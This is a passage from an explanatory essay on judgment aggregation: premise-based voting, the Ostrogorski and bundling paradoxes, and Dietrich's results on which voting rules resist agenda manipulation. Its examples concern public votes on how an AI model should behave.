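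Premises built from logic alone cause a further difficulty. If 20% of people support C and its opponents split equally on R, then "C or R" and "C or not R" each get 60% support. A two-thirds requirement rejects both, although at least one of them must be true. The group therefore contradicts itself, even though it reaches the result most people want, which is that parents get no access.

### Links that no quota can repair

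Some questions combine premises in more complicated ways. Suppose the company should offer its new feature if and only if at least two of four claims hold.

| | Safe | Useful | Fair | Cheap | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

All three voters want the feature, but only "safe" wins a majority, so a premise vote rejects it. The group could lower the threshold for accepting a claim to one vote in three. Suppose, though, that the first voter accepts only "safe", the second only "useful" and the third only "fair". All three oppose the feature, but these three claims pass, so the feature goes ahead.

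Nehring shows that if a policy needs at least L of K premises, the average quota must be at least 1 − 1/L to protect a unanimous "no", and at most 1/(K − L + 1) to protect a unanimous "yes". For two out of four, no quotas can do both, because the average would have to be at least one half and at most one third. For two out of three, both limits equal one half, so majority voting works as long as the number of voters is odd. It can still overrule most voters, as the "safe", "useful" and "fair" example showed, but it can't overrule all of them.

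When the verdict is "yes" if at least two of four premises are accepted, every rule that decides each premise separately will sometimes override a unanimous verdict, unless one person dictates every answer. Nehring proved this with a theorem that classifies the links between premises and verdict by whether any premise is necessary or sufficient on its own, and here none is. The theorem assumes that accepting one more premise never turns a "yes" into a "no".

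| How the policy depends on its premises | Example | What it takes to protect every unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each premise in turn is necessary or sufficient for what remains | P and (Q or S) | A suitable quota for each premise |
| No premise is necessary or sufficient, and the link is simple | At least two of P, Q and S | Majority voting |
| No premise is necessary or sufficient, and the link is more complex | At least two of P, Q, S and T | One person decides everything |
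| One premise is sufficient, and the rest form a simple link | P, or at least two of Q, S and T | A single vote is enough to pass P |
| One premise is sufficient, and the rest form a more complex link | P, or at least two of Q, S, T and U | One person decides at least one premise |

A link is simple if every minimal set of premises that guarantees a "yes", and every minimal set of rejections that guarantees a "no", has at most two members. Bovens and Rabinowicz's form "(A or B) and (C or D)" is simple, so a majority vote on the four detailed propositions in the leaked-document example can never override a unanimous panel. A link is never simple if five or more premises matter and none is necessary or sufficient.

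The quotas can become extreme, although the first row of the table looks encouraging. Nehring gives a link with six premises in which at least one premise must have a quota of either 90% or 10%. A plain "and" of six premises needs a quota of only 83%.

A group can escape the theorem if it stops deciding each premise separately. Under the rule Nehring calls "maxmin", the group considers every consistent set of collective answers and picks the one whose least popular answer has the most support. It never overrides a unanimous verdict, because a set that did so would contain an answer nobody supports. Nehring illustrates the drawback with seven judges and a claim that needs both duty and negligence. At first, four of the seven deny the duty, four accept negligence, and the court awards no damages. Then two judges change their minds about the duty, so five now accept it, while five still oppose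 damages. The majorities for duty, for negligence and against damages are inconsistent, so the rule overturns the weakest, the four to three for negligence. The court's finding on negligence has changed although no judge's opinion on it has. He regards such a finding as a rationalization after the fact.

### Dividing the premises between groups

A drafter who has split a question can also send the parts to different people. It seems sensible to let the public settle questions of value and specialists settle questions of fact. In the tutor example, the public would vote on X and a panel of education researchers on Y. Suppose every member of the public accepts X but doubts Y, while every researcher accepts Y but rejects X. Both claims pass unanimously and parents get access, although nobody in either group supports giving it to them.

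Nehring, who credits a two-person version of this example to Dietrich and List, proved that the result can contradict a unanimous verdict whenever two premises have entirely separate sets of judges. This holds for every link in which accepting more premises never turns acceptance of the conclusion into rejection, including the plain "and". The same contradiction can arise when everyone votes on every premise by weighted majority, but specialists get more weight on some premises than on others.

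These results assume that everyone already knows everyone else's opinion and still disagrees. As Nehring acknowledges, this removes much of the reason to consult specialists, who are useful because they have information that others lack. If hearing the researchers' view of teenagers would persuade the public, the unanimous opposition would disappear. The objection is strongest where people have heard the specialists and remain unconvinced.

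### When a group may overrule all its members

Nehring thinks overriding a unanimous verdict can be acceptable. In his example, two partners will share the profits of an investment equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two unrelated events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner puts the chances of the two events at 90% and 10%, the other at 10% and 90%. Both therefore estimate the chance of success at 9% and would decline. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for each, which puts the chance of success at 25% and makes the investment well worth making.

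Nehring argues that the partners should decline, because their own money is at stake and overruling them would be paternalistic. Reasonable people can disagree about probabilities, and people are entitled to make mistakes in their own affairs. He allows that good collective reasons might sometimes justify siding with a minority, but says that where everyone agrees on the outcome, there is "no need for legitimation without contestation".

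Suppose the same two people are trustees investing for a child. Their own wishes no longer count, and their opinions matter only as information. If the evidence about one event has no bearing on the other, their separate estimates already contain everything they know. Their shared "no" to the combined question then adds no information, and they may properly invest. Nehring admits that this is somewhat paradoxical, since either of them should decline as sole trustee.

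People who vote on the behavior of an assistant they use themselves resemble the partners. Adults who decide whether parents may read a teenager's conversations are closer to the trustees, though parents have interests of their own. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. The trustee argument is also weaker for a claim like X, because votes about what parents are entitled to know may not be evidence in the way that probability estimates are. Nehring's groups also agree beforehand on the premises and how these determine the decision. A drafter who picked X and Y because both would pass cannot rely on an argument about groups that chose their premises for good reasons.

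### How often such patterns arise

List calculated how likely a group voting by majority is to accept both premises but reject the conclusion. In his model, each person independently has a fixed chance of accepting both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. The table gives the probability of this reversal for groups of different sizes.

| Chances (both / first only / second only / neither) | 3 people | 31 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
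|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11% | 50% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 24% | 19% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 44% | 42% | 26% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 91% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |

Luck strongly affects the result in small groups. As the group grows, its actual shares come closer to the underlying chances. The probability of a reversal then approaches 100% if the chances satisfy the same inequalities as c, a and b in the tutor example, with c below one half, and 0% if they clearly violate any of these. It can approach another value only if the chances lie exactly on a boundary, as the four equal ones do. For a population with the tutor example's shares, consulting more people makes the drafter's result more certain. A random panel of 101 people would produce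 the reversal about 70% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 more than 99% of the time.

Some of these reversals are improvements. List also considered voters who each have the same probability, between 50% and 71%, of being right about each premise. If both premises of an "and" question are true, a large group of these voters will almost certainly accept both premises but reject the conclusion in a direct vote. At 60%, for instance, only 36% of the voters get both premises right. In this case the premise vote gives the correct answer and the direct vote does not. If either premise is false, both procedures tend to reject the conclusion, and reversals become rare as the group grows. A mismatch between the two votes therefore doesn't prove that anyone has manipulated the agenda. This holds only if the premises have right answers and voters are better than chance at finding them.

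List suggested that reversals are more likely than Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When voters are modestly competent, the probability of such a cycle falls toward zero as the group grows, while reversals can become nearly certain. His evidence from real votes was indirect. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied three related environmental propositions in California's 1990 referendums. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but less than 6% of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. List noted that this would be a reversal only if some further decision had depended on the whole combination.

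*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) uses a more general model that covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any quota. It lets people's underlying opinions depend on one another in any way and adds independent random variation to each. Under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of a reversal is zero, falls towards zero as the group grows, or stays above some fixed level. A large group is therefore not enough on its own to prevent reversals. Liu and Xia also note that there is little data on real cases, partly because bodies such as courts make few decisions of this kind and keep the details private. Kornhauser and Sager may be right that the choice of procedure seldom matters in practice, but nobody has counted how often it does.

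These probabilities all assume that nobody chose the premises for their effect. A drafter can consider many pairs of premises and needs only one that reverses the verdict. If each of ten pairs had an independent 25% chance of doing so, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. The drafter would still have to know roughly how opinion divides on each pair to identify it.

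## How combining several claims in one proposition changes the result

A drafter can also merge separate claims into one proposition, so that people must accept or reject them together. The combined proposition can pass even when every claim in it would fail a majority vote on its own.

### Three features that fail alone and pass together

Suppose a company asks five people about three possible features of its assistant. It could remember past conversations, start conversations itself, and recommend products.

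| | Remember | Start conversations | Recommend products | All three as a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Each feature gets two votes out of five and fails. If the company offers only the package, voters 3, 4 and 5 each like two of its three features and vote for it, so all three pass. If we swap every "yes" and "no", each feature passes but the package fails.

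This is the Ostrogorski paradox. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces the name to a 1976 article by Rae and Daudt, who were interested in political parties. A party's platform also combines several positions, so a party can win while holding minority views on most issues.

The last column depends on how people judge a package of claims. Someone who reads "the assistant should do all three" as a strict "and" will reject it unless they accept every part, and if everyone reads it that way, the package gets no votes. The paradox arises only when voters accept a part they dislike for the sake of the parts they like.

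### A chair who chooses the packages

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) models a chair who wants a committee to approve every issue on a list. She can group the issues into packages however she likes, including packages of one issue. The issues are independent, so a voter's opinion on one doesn't depend on what happens to another. Each voter approves a package if they support at least half of its issues, and the package passes or fails as a whole by majority vote.

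The chair can't win every issue if fewer than a quarter of all answers are "yes". A package passes only if at least half the voters each support at least half of its issues, so at least a quarter of the answers must be "yes". In the table above, 6 of the 15 answers (40%) are "yes".

Finding a division that wins every issue is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every possible set of opinions. Even with a single package, a chair can't always build a winning one by adding one proposal at a time. *How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions* (Alon, Bredereck and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four voters who would unanimously accept one package of three proposals and another of all five, but no package of four.

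This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because it only matters for long lists of issues. There are 678,570 ways to divide 11 issues into packages, and a computer can try them all.

Alon, Falik and their co-authors then ask how often a winning division exists. They suppose that each voter agrees with the chair on each issue with the same probability p, as if by separate tosses of a weighted coin. Their answer changes abruptly at one half:

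- If p is one half or more, a division that wins every issue almost always exists once the list is long enough, and the chair can find it quickly.
- If p is below one half, she almost always fails to win even one issue, unless there are very few voters compared with the number of issues.

At exactly one half, "yes" and "no" are interchangeable, so the chair can get any combination of approvals and rejections she wants.

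### Why the line falls at one half

Large packages exaggerate whatever tendency voters already have. If a voter has a 55% chance of supporting each issue, the chance that they support most of a package is 57% with three issues and 84% with 101. When voters lean towards supporting the issues, the chair can therefore win more votes by putting them all into one package.

If p is 45%, combining issues hurts her. The chance that a voter supports most of the package falls to 43% for three issues and 16% for 101. She would do better with single issues, but with 1,001 voters, each would still have less than one chance in a thousand of winning a majority. Adding issues raises the chance that at least one wins, but to keep that chance from shrinking, the number of issues would have to grow exponentially with the number of voters.

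When average support is exactly one half, there is no tendency to exaggerate, so the chair has to create one. She takes the issues that are slightly less popular than average (with 1,000 voters, those with 485 to 492 supporters, about 15% of the list) and groups them in threes. Most of these triples fail, but at least one in 200 has its support spread as efficiently as in the five-voter table and passes. The winning triples contain less than their share of "yes" answers, so average support among all the other issues is slightly above one half. She puts those into one huge package, and if the list is long enough, the small surplus makes it pass.

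On the proof's cautious estimates, the chair needs a list of about 4,000 issues before she can expect even one winning triple. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem alone about a ballot with ten questions.

The result for p below one half also needs a correction. Alon and colleagues count a voter who supports exactly half of a package as approving it, so a voter approves a package of two issues if they support either one. If p is 40%, then 64% of voters will support at least one of any two issues. In a large electorate every pair passes, although every issue would fail alone. Pairing works whenever p is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. The threshold is one half only if voters reject packages they half support, or if every package has an odd number of issues. A chair has much more power than the theorem suggests when voters approve packages they half support.

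### When packages help a group and when they harm it

Voting on several issues as a package saves time and sometimes gives the same result as voting on them separately. If every issue has 65% support, a large package will almost certainly pass, and so would each issue on its own. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) measures what a group loses by bundling when opinion is more evenly divided. One score gives each voter +1 for every issue decided their way and −1 for every other issue, then takes the average. Another compares the number of issues on which the majority gets its way with the number on which it doesn't.

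Random packages have slightly positive scores on average, which Jones and his co-authors count as a point in favor of packaging. But a positive score only means that the group did better than it would have with the opposite decision. With 101 voters, 101 issues and evenly divided opinion, the co-authors' formula gives an average of about 0.006 on the first score, while separate votes would give about 0.08. Randomly dividing the package into smaller ones recovers part of the difference.

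Deliberately designed packages can distort the result far more. In one example, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine issues, seven of which would have passed separately. Grouping issues by popularity doesn't prevent this. Jones and his co-authors constructed a case with 13 voters in which a package of 11 popular issues gets only two votes, while a package of 10 unpopular ones passes with three against.

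Such extreme reversals seldom happen by chance. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (Gehrlein and Merlin, 2021) considers the strict version, in which the majority verdict on the package is the opposite of the majority verdict on every issue in it, and puts its probability below 2% for three issues and a large electorate. *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe* (Mbih and Valeu, 2016) uses a looser definition, counting every case in which the vote on three issues together conflicts with the verdict on at least two of them. It gives a probability of about 17% in large electorates, assuming that every way of distributing voters among the possible sets of opinions is equally likely.

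A chair could also group issues deliberately to defeat the majority. When Jones and colleagues generated random opinions on 13 issues and tried every division into odd-sized packages, they could nearly always find one that defeated the majority on more than two thirds of the issues. They then used answers from a 2020 survey of American voters to form 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched for the division of 11 political issues that was worst for the majority. Every committee had a division under which the minority view won on most issues, usually seven or eight of them, and in one committee ten.

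This is better evidence than the coin tosses, since the opinions are real and follow party lines. But the model can't represent indifference, so the study dropped everyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which cut the sample from 8,280 people to 844. It also left out the four issues with the most agreement. The result therefore describes a committee whose members have a view on every issue and are deciding the questions that divide them most. In the model, the agenda-setter also knows every member's opinions exactly.

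### Unequal weights, linked opinions and disliked parts

In all these models, every issue matters equally to every voter. If voter 5 in the table above instead dislikes an assistant remembering conversations more than they like the other two features, they will vote against the package and it will fail. But if most voters care more about one popular claim than about all the others combined, the drafter can attach any number of unpopular claims to it and they will all pass.

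*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends an older rule by Carl Wagner to voters who weigh issues differently. If the majority's positions across all issues have at least 75% support on average, counted by weight, the package of those positions cannot lose to its exact opposite. This is the one-quarter limit on the chair stated in terms of the majority positions, since the minority positions then have at most 25% support on average.

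Opinions are also rarely independent, and if everyone supports either the whole list or none of it, neither merging nor splitting the claims changes anything. Baharav and her co-authors describe a less extreme pattern that protects the majority when all voters give the issues the same weights. In this pattern, the issues can be ordered, after rewording some as their negations if necessary, so that each voter's "yes" answers form an unbroken run from one end. The package of majority positions then never loses to a rival package. But a drafter could still slip an unpopular claim in among popular ones if voters aren't offered the majority position as an alternative.

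Merging claims can also be legitimate when a person's vote on one depends on what the group decides about the other. For example, someone may want the assistant to start conversations only if it remembers earlier ones. They don't know how to vote on starting conversations until the group has decided on memory, so a single question about both may suit them better.

The assumption of sincere voting matters less here, because a voter who can only answer "yes" or "no", and whose opinions don't depend on one another, gains nothing by voting against a package they prefer. The assumption that people add up the parts they like and subtract the parts they don't is more doubtful. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) reports survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults, some of whom read an argument for or against a trade agreement joined to a statement about abortion. Adding the statement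 reduced the trade argument's effect by 13 to 20 percentage points among people who disagreed with the statement, and didn't measurably increase it among people who agreed.

Bonomi tested whether a message persuades people, not how they vote on a package, and the effect disappeared when the two statements came from different sources. Still, if disliked parts also count for more than liked ones in a vote, packages will fail more often than the models predict. That would make it harder for a chair to get a package approved and easier to sink a popular policy by putting it in a package.

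### What a vote for "honest, kind and brief" leaves out

Suppose 100 people vote on the principle "The assistant should be honest, kind and brief", and it passes by 60 to 40. If people vote "yes" when they accept at least two of the three parts, very different opinions could lie behind that result:

| Opinions of the 100 people | Honest | Kind | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 accept all three, 40 accept only "honest" | 100 | 60 | 60 |
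| 60 accept only "honest" and "kind", 40 accept only "honest" | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 accept each possible pair, 40 accept nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows the Ostrogorski pattern again, but it is far-fetched for this principle because few people would reject honesty. The middle row is more worrying, because the company can report that 60% of the public voted for short answers even though nobody in that scenario wants them.

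If everyone had read the principle as a strict "and", 60 votes would have meant at least 60% support for each part. The total doesn't show how people read it. A defeat would have been just as hard to interpret, since a "no" to the whole principle doesn't show which part the voter rejected.

People also write compound principles without any strategy in mind. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, found that a single survey answer about how AI should behave often contained several principles, so they had a language model separate them. Separating principles is also a form of drafting. In the paper's printed example, the model kept "friendly and uplifting" together as one principle and dropped the sentence "Always be respectful".

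Separate votes on honesty, kindness and brevity would show how much support each has, but not which should give way when they conflict. For example, a user who asks for an opinion on a bad poem can get an honest answer or a comforting one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the instruction to be "helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests giving participants examples where principles conflict so they can indicate which matter more. Here, participants could see a blunt reply and a gentle reply to the bad poem and choose which one the assistant should send.

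## Which voting rules resist a change of agenda

A drafter can reverse a majority verdict by swapping, splitting or merging propositions. Dietrich worked out in his 2016 paper which voting rules prevent this. Nearly all of them either let one person decide or ignore the participants altogether.

### A rule for every agenda

An aggregation rule handles only one agenda. To study what happens when the drafter changes the agenda, Dietrich uses aggregation systems, which assign one rule to each agenda the drafter can propose. A simple system takes a majority vote on each proposition, whichever two questions the drafter asks. Other systems use quite different rules for different agendas.

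The drafter's choice of agendas may be limited. A bank's chair can reword a financial question but can't remove finance from the board's business, and an organization may allow at most three questions at a time. Dietrich's definitions apply under any such limits, as long as each question that can appear on an agenda could also be asked alone.

The group has at least three participants, who answer every question without contradicting themselves. The rule must always return complete and consistent collective answers, with no ties. Participants also hold the same opinions whichever agenda they see. Dietrich notes that if people's opinions shifted with the agenda, a drafter would have more ways to influence the result, but he doesn't model this.

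### Three kinds of resistance

Dietrich's term for resistance to the drafter is "agenda-insensitivity", and he distinguishes three kinds.

- **Basic** resistance protects propositions that are on both agendas. The group must give each of them the same answer either way.
- **Full** resistance also protects answers that only follow by logic. Any proposition in the scope of both agendas must get the same answer, whether the group votes on it or derives it.
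- **Focal** resistance protects only the propositions that every participant accepts, again including those that merely follow from their answers.

In the satire example, majority voting has basic resistance as long as the drafter may ask only two of the three questions. A passes whether it is paired with B or E, and E fails whether it is paired with A or B. Majority voting lacks full resistance, because the votes on A and B imply E, but the group rejects E when it votes on A and E.

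Nehring's three judges show a failure of focal resistance, since separate votes on the three elements award damages that all of them would refuse.

| Example | The two agendas | Basic | Full | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | A and B, or A and E | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Therapy panel | C alone, or P and Q | Nothing to protect | Fails | Holds |
| Three judges | Damages alone, or the three elements | Nothing to protect | Fails | Fails |
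| Leaked document | Four detailed claims, or two conditions | Nothing to protect | Fails | Fails |

Basic resistance protects only the propositions that appear on both agendas, so it is a weak guarantee against a drafter who replaces the whole ballot.

Focal resistance fails in the leaked-document example. The failure is easy to miss because the three voters disagree about whether to write the summary. But they all believe that at least one of the four detailed claims is true, since each of them accepts at least one. The detailed vote rejects all four claims, while the vote on the two conditions accepts both conditions, which implies that at least two of the claims are true.

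The central bank chair's change of agenda violates none of the three definitions, because "prices will rise" is outside the scope of his new agenda. Dietrich's 2006 paper covers such cases by also assuming that a group never requires more support to accept a claim than to accept a stronger claim that implies it. The "if and only if" version of the chair's agenda always settles whether prices will rise, so it does violate full resistance.

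### What basic resistance requires

An aggregation system has basic resistance exactly when it is independent and coherent. Independence requires the collective judgment on a proposition to depend only on individual judgments on that proposition. If it depended on anything else, a drafter could change that judgment by adding or removing other questions.

The premise-based procedure violates independence when the conclusion is also on the agenda. The therapy panel would accept C if P and Q were on the same ballot, but reject it if the drafter removed them.

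Coherence requires that when a group adds questions to an agenda, people can answer them in some way that preserves the group's earlier conclusions, however they answered the original questions. Suppose a company requires a simple majority for A when it asks about A alone, and a two-thirds majority when it also asks about B. Each rule is independent, since votes on B never affect the verdict on A. But if 60% of people accept A, it passes on the first agenda and fails on the second, however people vote on B, so the rules violate coherence. Together, independence and coherence mean that the group applies the same test to a proposition on every agenda that includes it.

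### Full resistance and its price

Full resistance requires independence on the whole scope, which means the group must settle every proposition that its agenda settles, including those it only derives, solely from individual opinions on that proposition. Full resistance also requires strong coherence, which extends coherence to any new agenda that settles everything the old one did, even if the two share no wording. A group must therefore treat equivalent agendas alike.

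No acceptable system can meet these requirements. Full resistance requires the rule for any agenda with more than one issue, or yes-or-no question, to be dictatorial or constant. A dictatorial rule always adopts one particular person's answers, and a constant rule always gives the same answers, whatever anyone thinks. A question doesn't count as an issue if it has only one possible answer or rewords a question already asked.

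The satire vote illustrates why. The scope of A and B includes the four complete policies, which had 340, 330, 330 and 0 supporters. Exactly one of the four must win, but independence on the scope requires the group to accept or reject each policy based only on who supports it. No policy wins if the threshold is a majority, and three win if it is 30%. The group can't simply choose the policy with the most supporters, because that would require comparing its support with the support for the others.

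Dietrich proved in 2006 that if a group judges each complete set of answers only by who holds it, and always accepts exactly one set, then its rule is either dictatorial, always adopting the same person's answers, or constant, always giving the same answers whatever people think. He did not assume that the group follows unanimous opinions, so his result allows constant rules. A company that decides the outcome of its consultation beforehand is using a constant rule, and no drafter can manipulate the result.

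The result also applies to smaller agendas. If the drafter could have asked about A and B together, full resistance requires the rule for A alone to be dictatorial or constant too. Banning longer ballots would avoid this, but the company could then never ask two questions at once.

### Respecting what everyone implies

Focal resistance is easier to achieve. It is paired with a mild background condition, unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt the participants' answers whenever they all answer the whole agenda identically. A system meets both conditions exactly when every one of its rules satisfies what Dietrich calls implicit consensus preservation, which requires that any proposition in the agenda's scope that follows from each participant's answers also follows from the group's answers.

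This condition is equivalent to requiring that the group's complete set of answers be identical to some participant's. Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's answers each imply the statement "everything Ana accepts is true, or everything Ben accepts is true, or everything Cleo accepts is true", so the group's answers must imply it too. Since the group has answered every question, this is possible only if its answers match those of Ana, Ben or Cleo.

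This doesn't make anyone a dictator, since the person whose answers the group adopts can change with the opinions. For example, the group could adopt the most common complete answer sheet and break ties in favor of the sheet held by whoever comes first on a fixed list. This rule has focal resistance on any list of agendas. In the satire example, the 340 people who would allow satire of both parties form the largest camp, so their policy wins whichever two questions the drafter asks.

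But the rule lacks basic resistance, because a drafter can split a majority by adding a question. Suppose 60 of 100 people would allow satire of party L. If the company asks only about L, they win. Now the drafter adds a question about party R. The 60 split 30 to 30 on it, while the 40 who would forbid satire of L would all allow satire of R. The most common answer sheet, with 40 supporters, is now one that forbids satire of L.

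Implicit consensus preservation is also a demanding condition. Suppose three people rank the tones neutral, warm, playful and formal for an assistant. Each puts a different tone first, but all three put neutral second. The Borda count, a common method, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Neutral gets six points. If each of the other tones comes first once, third once and last once, they get four points each, so neutral wins. The condition forbids this result because everyone agrees that neutral is only second best. Dietrich mentions the Borda count as one of many standard methods that can break the condition in this way. But choosing neutral looks like a reasonable compromise here, which is a reason to doubt that a group should respect every implied consensus.

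### Two modest demands together

A system can have either basic resistance or focal resistance, but rarely both. If it has both and preserves unanimity, its rule for an agenda must be dictatorial unless the agenda has at most two issues or is nested. An agenda is nested if its propositions, with some replaced by their negations if necessary, can be ordered so that each implies the next. As with full resistance, an exempt agenda loses its exemption if the drafter could also have proposed a larger, non-exempt agenda that contains it.

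Majority voting is enough for two issues, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who gave the same two answers as the group. With three issues, there may be no member who belongs to all three majorities, as in the case of the three judges.

This result rests on a theorem about single agendas. If a rule is independent and respects every implied consensus, it must be dictatorial, unless the agenda is nested or has at most two issues. The theorem resembles an older one that extends a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow to judgments. Arrow proved that no acceptable method can combine people's rankings of three or more options while comparing each pair of options separately. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, proved the full version of this older theorem for judgments, and Dietrich and List independently proved that its conditions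 on the agenda are enough to force dictatorship.

The Arrow-like theorem assumes independence and only the mild unanimity preservation. In return, it applies to far fewer agendas. Dictatorship follows exactly when an agenda has two properties:

- **Path-connectedness.** A chain of inferences leads from any proposition on the agenda to any other. Each step may use further propositions from the agenda as extra assumptions, as long as these don't settle the matter by themselves.
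- **Pair-negatability.** Some set of propositions on the agenda is contradictory, though removing any one of them would end the contradiction, and it becomes consistent if two of them are replaced by their negations.

### Why "P and Q" escapes the older theorem

The agenda of P, Q and "P and Q" is not path-connected, because no chain of inferences leads from rejecting one of these propositions to accepting another. A rejection can only lead to further rejections. If "P and Q" is false and P is true, for example, then Q is false. A group can therefore reject each proposition unless every participant accepts it. If everyone accepts P and everyone accepts Q, then everyone accepts "P and Q", so contradictions never arise. The rule is independent, preserves unanimity and has no dictator.

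Requiring unanimity is not very attractive, since any participant can block anything. It also doesn't respect implied consensus. On the therapy panel, P, Q and C would all fail, because none of them has three votes. But Ana, Ben and Cleo each accept at least one of P and Q, so they would unanimously approve "P or Q" if a drafter put it on the ballot, even though the votes on P and Q imply a no. This is why Dietrich's theorem applies to the agenda even though the Arrow-like theorem doesn't.

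Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, also assume that extra support never hurts a proposition, and require only that every consistent set of answers can win under some combination of voters' opinions. They show that, for an agenda of this kind, every such rule that satisfies independence is an oligarchy, in which a fixed set of people decides whenever its members agree and the default applies when they don't. The oligarchy can include everyone, as in the rule above, or consist of a single dictator. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) extends the result to rules that satisfy the conditions only approximately, though the tolerance shrinks with the square of the number of voters.

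The satire agenda of A, B and E also escapes the Arrow-like theorem, because it is path-connected but not pair-negatable. If the number of voters is odd, the group can avoid a dictator by accepting a proposition exactly when an odd number of people accept it. The group's answers are then always consistent, and any proposition that everyone accepts passes. But one more vote for a proposition can defeat it, and Nehring and Puppe prove that if the group excludes rules that allow this, only dictatorship remains.

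The odd-number rule also fails to respect implied consensus. Suppose one voter would allow satire of both parties, one of L only, and one of R only. A and B fail because each gets two votes, an even number, while E passes with one vote. The assistant may therefore mock neither party, even though every voter would allow satire of at least one.

Mathematicians are still extending these theorems. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) drops the assumption that a group follows unanimous opinions. Kretz and Puppe (2025) apply the framework to choices from menus of options and find that strict consistency requirements on those choices lead to dictatorship, while some other requirements allow oligarchies.

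### How a winning group shrinks to one person

The proof of Dietrich's theorem is easiest to follow for the agenda of P, Q and C, where C is "P and Q". It assumes a rule that is independent and respects every implied consensus, and tracks which groups of participants are "winning" for each proposition. A group is winning for a proposition if the proposition passes when everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it.

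The proof first shows that the same groups are winning for every proposition. Suppose the members of some group accept both P and Q, and everyone else rejects both. Each person's answers then imply that P and Q are both true or both false, so the collective answers must imply this too. P therefore passes exactly when Q does. The same reasoning applies to any two propositions that can both be true and can both be false, such as P and "not Q", or P and C. Chains of such pairs link all the propositions on the agenda, so a group that wins for one proposition wins for all of them, including negations. This means that if people divide into two groups over a question, exactly one group is winning. Dietrich also shows that a winning group stays winning when more people join it.

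Now take any two winning groups, G and H, and give people the opinions of the therapy panel:

| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in both G and H (Cleo's opinions) | No | Yes | No |
| People in H but not G (Ana's opinions) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People outside H (Ben's opinions) | Yes | No | No |

The supporters of Q are exactly the members of H, so Q passes. Everyone in G rejects C, which is "P and Q", so "not C" passes as well. If Q is true and C is false, P must be false, so the full group rejects P. Only the people in both G and H reject P, so the overlap of two winning groups is also a winning group.

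Repeating this step produces a smallest winning group that lies inside all the others. It can't be empty, because the group as a whole must win when everyone agrees. If it had several members, one of them called Dana, then either Dana alone or everyone except Dana would be a winning group. Dana alone would be smaller than the smallest winning group, which is impossible. If everyone except Dana wins, then the overlap of that group with the smallest one also wins, and it is also too small. The smallest winning group must therefore have only one member, and any proposal that person accepts passes.

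### Why age limits are safe

Some real questions have the nested form. Suppose five people are deciding who may use an AI companion, and they all agree that if it is open to one age, it should be open to all older ages. They can set the minimum age at 13, 16, 18 or 21. The proposition that 13-year-olds should have access then implies that 16-year-olds should, which implies that 18-year-olds should.

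| Preferred minimum age | Access at 13 | Access at 16 | Access at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | No | No | Yes |
| 21 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each person's answers change from no to yes at most once, at the age they prefer. The majority answers do the same, and they match those of the person in the middle, who would set the limit at 16. This holds for any odd number of people. With an even number, Dietrich leaves one person out to avoid ties. The group always adopts the answers of one of its members, so it never overrules a unanimous opinion. Since each age gets its own majority vote, adding or removing other ages doesn't change the group's answer on that age. Dietrich's own examples of nested agendas are forecasts that prices will grow by at most a given percentage and predictions that a job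 candidate will publish fewer than a given number of papers.

Even here, whoever drafts the ballot keeps some influence. If the ballot covers only ages 13 and 18, the group bars 13-year-olds from using the AI companion and allows 18-year-olds to use it, but someone else has to decide about 16-year-olds.

Majority voting on age limits is safe only if the drafter has to word the propositions as thresholds. A drafter who can word them differently can change the result. Suppose the ballot asks whether 13-year-olds should have access and whether the minimum age should be exactly 16. The first proposal gets two votes out of five and the second gets one, so both fail. The minimum age must then be above 16, although three of the five people would admit 16-year-olds. This agenda is equivalent to one that asks about access at 13 and at 16, so majority voting still lacks full resistance. If all three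 propositions were on one ballot, the agenda would no longer be nested, and the majority verdicts would be inconsistent.

### Some rules are more exposed than others

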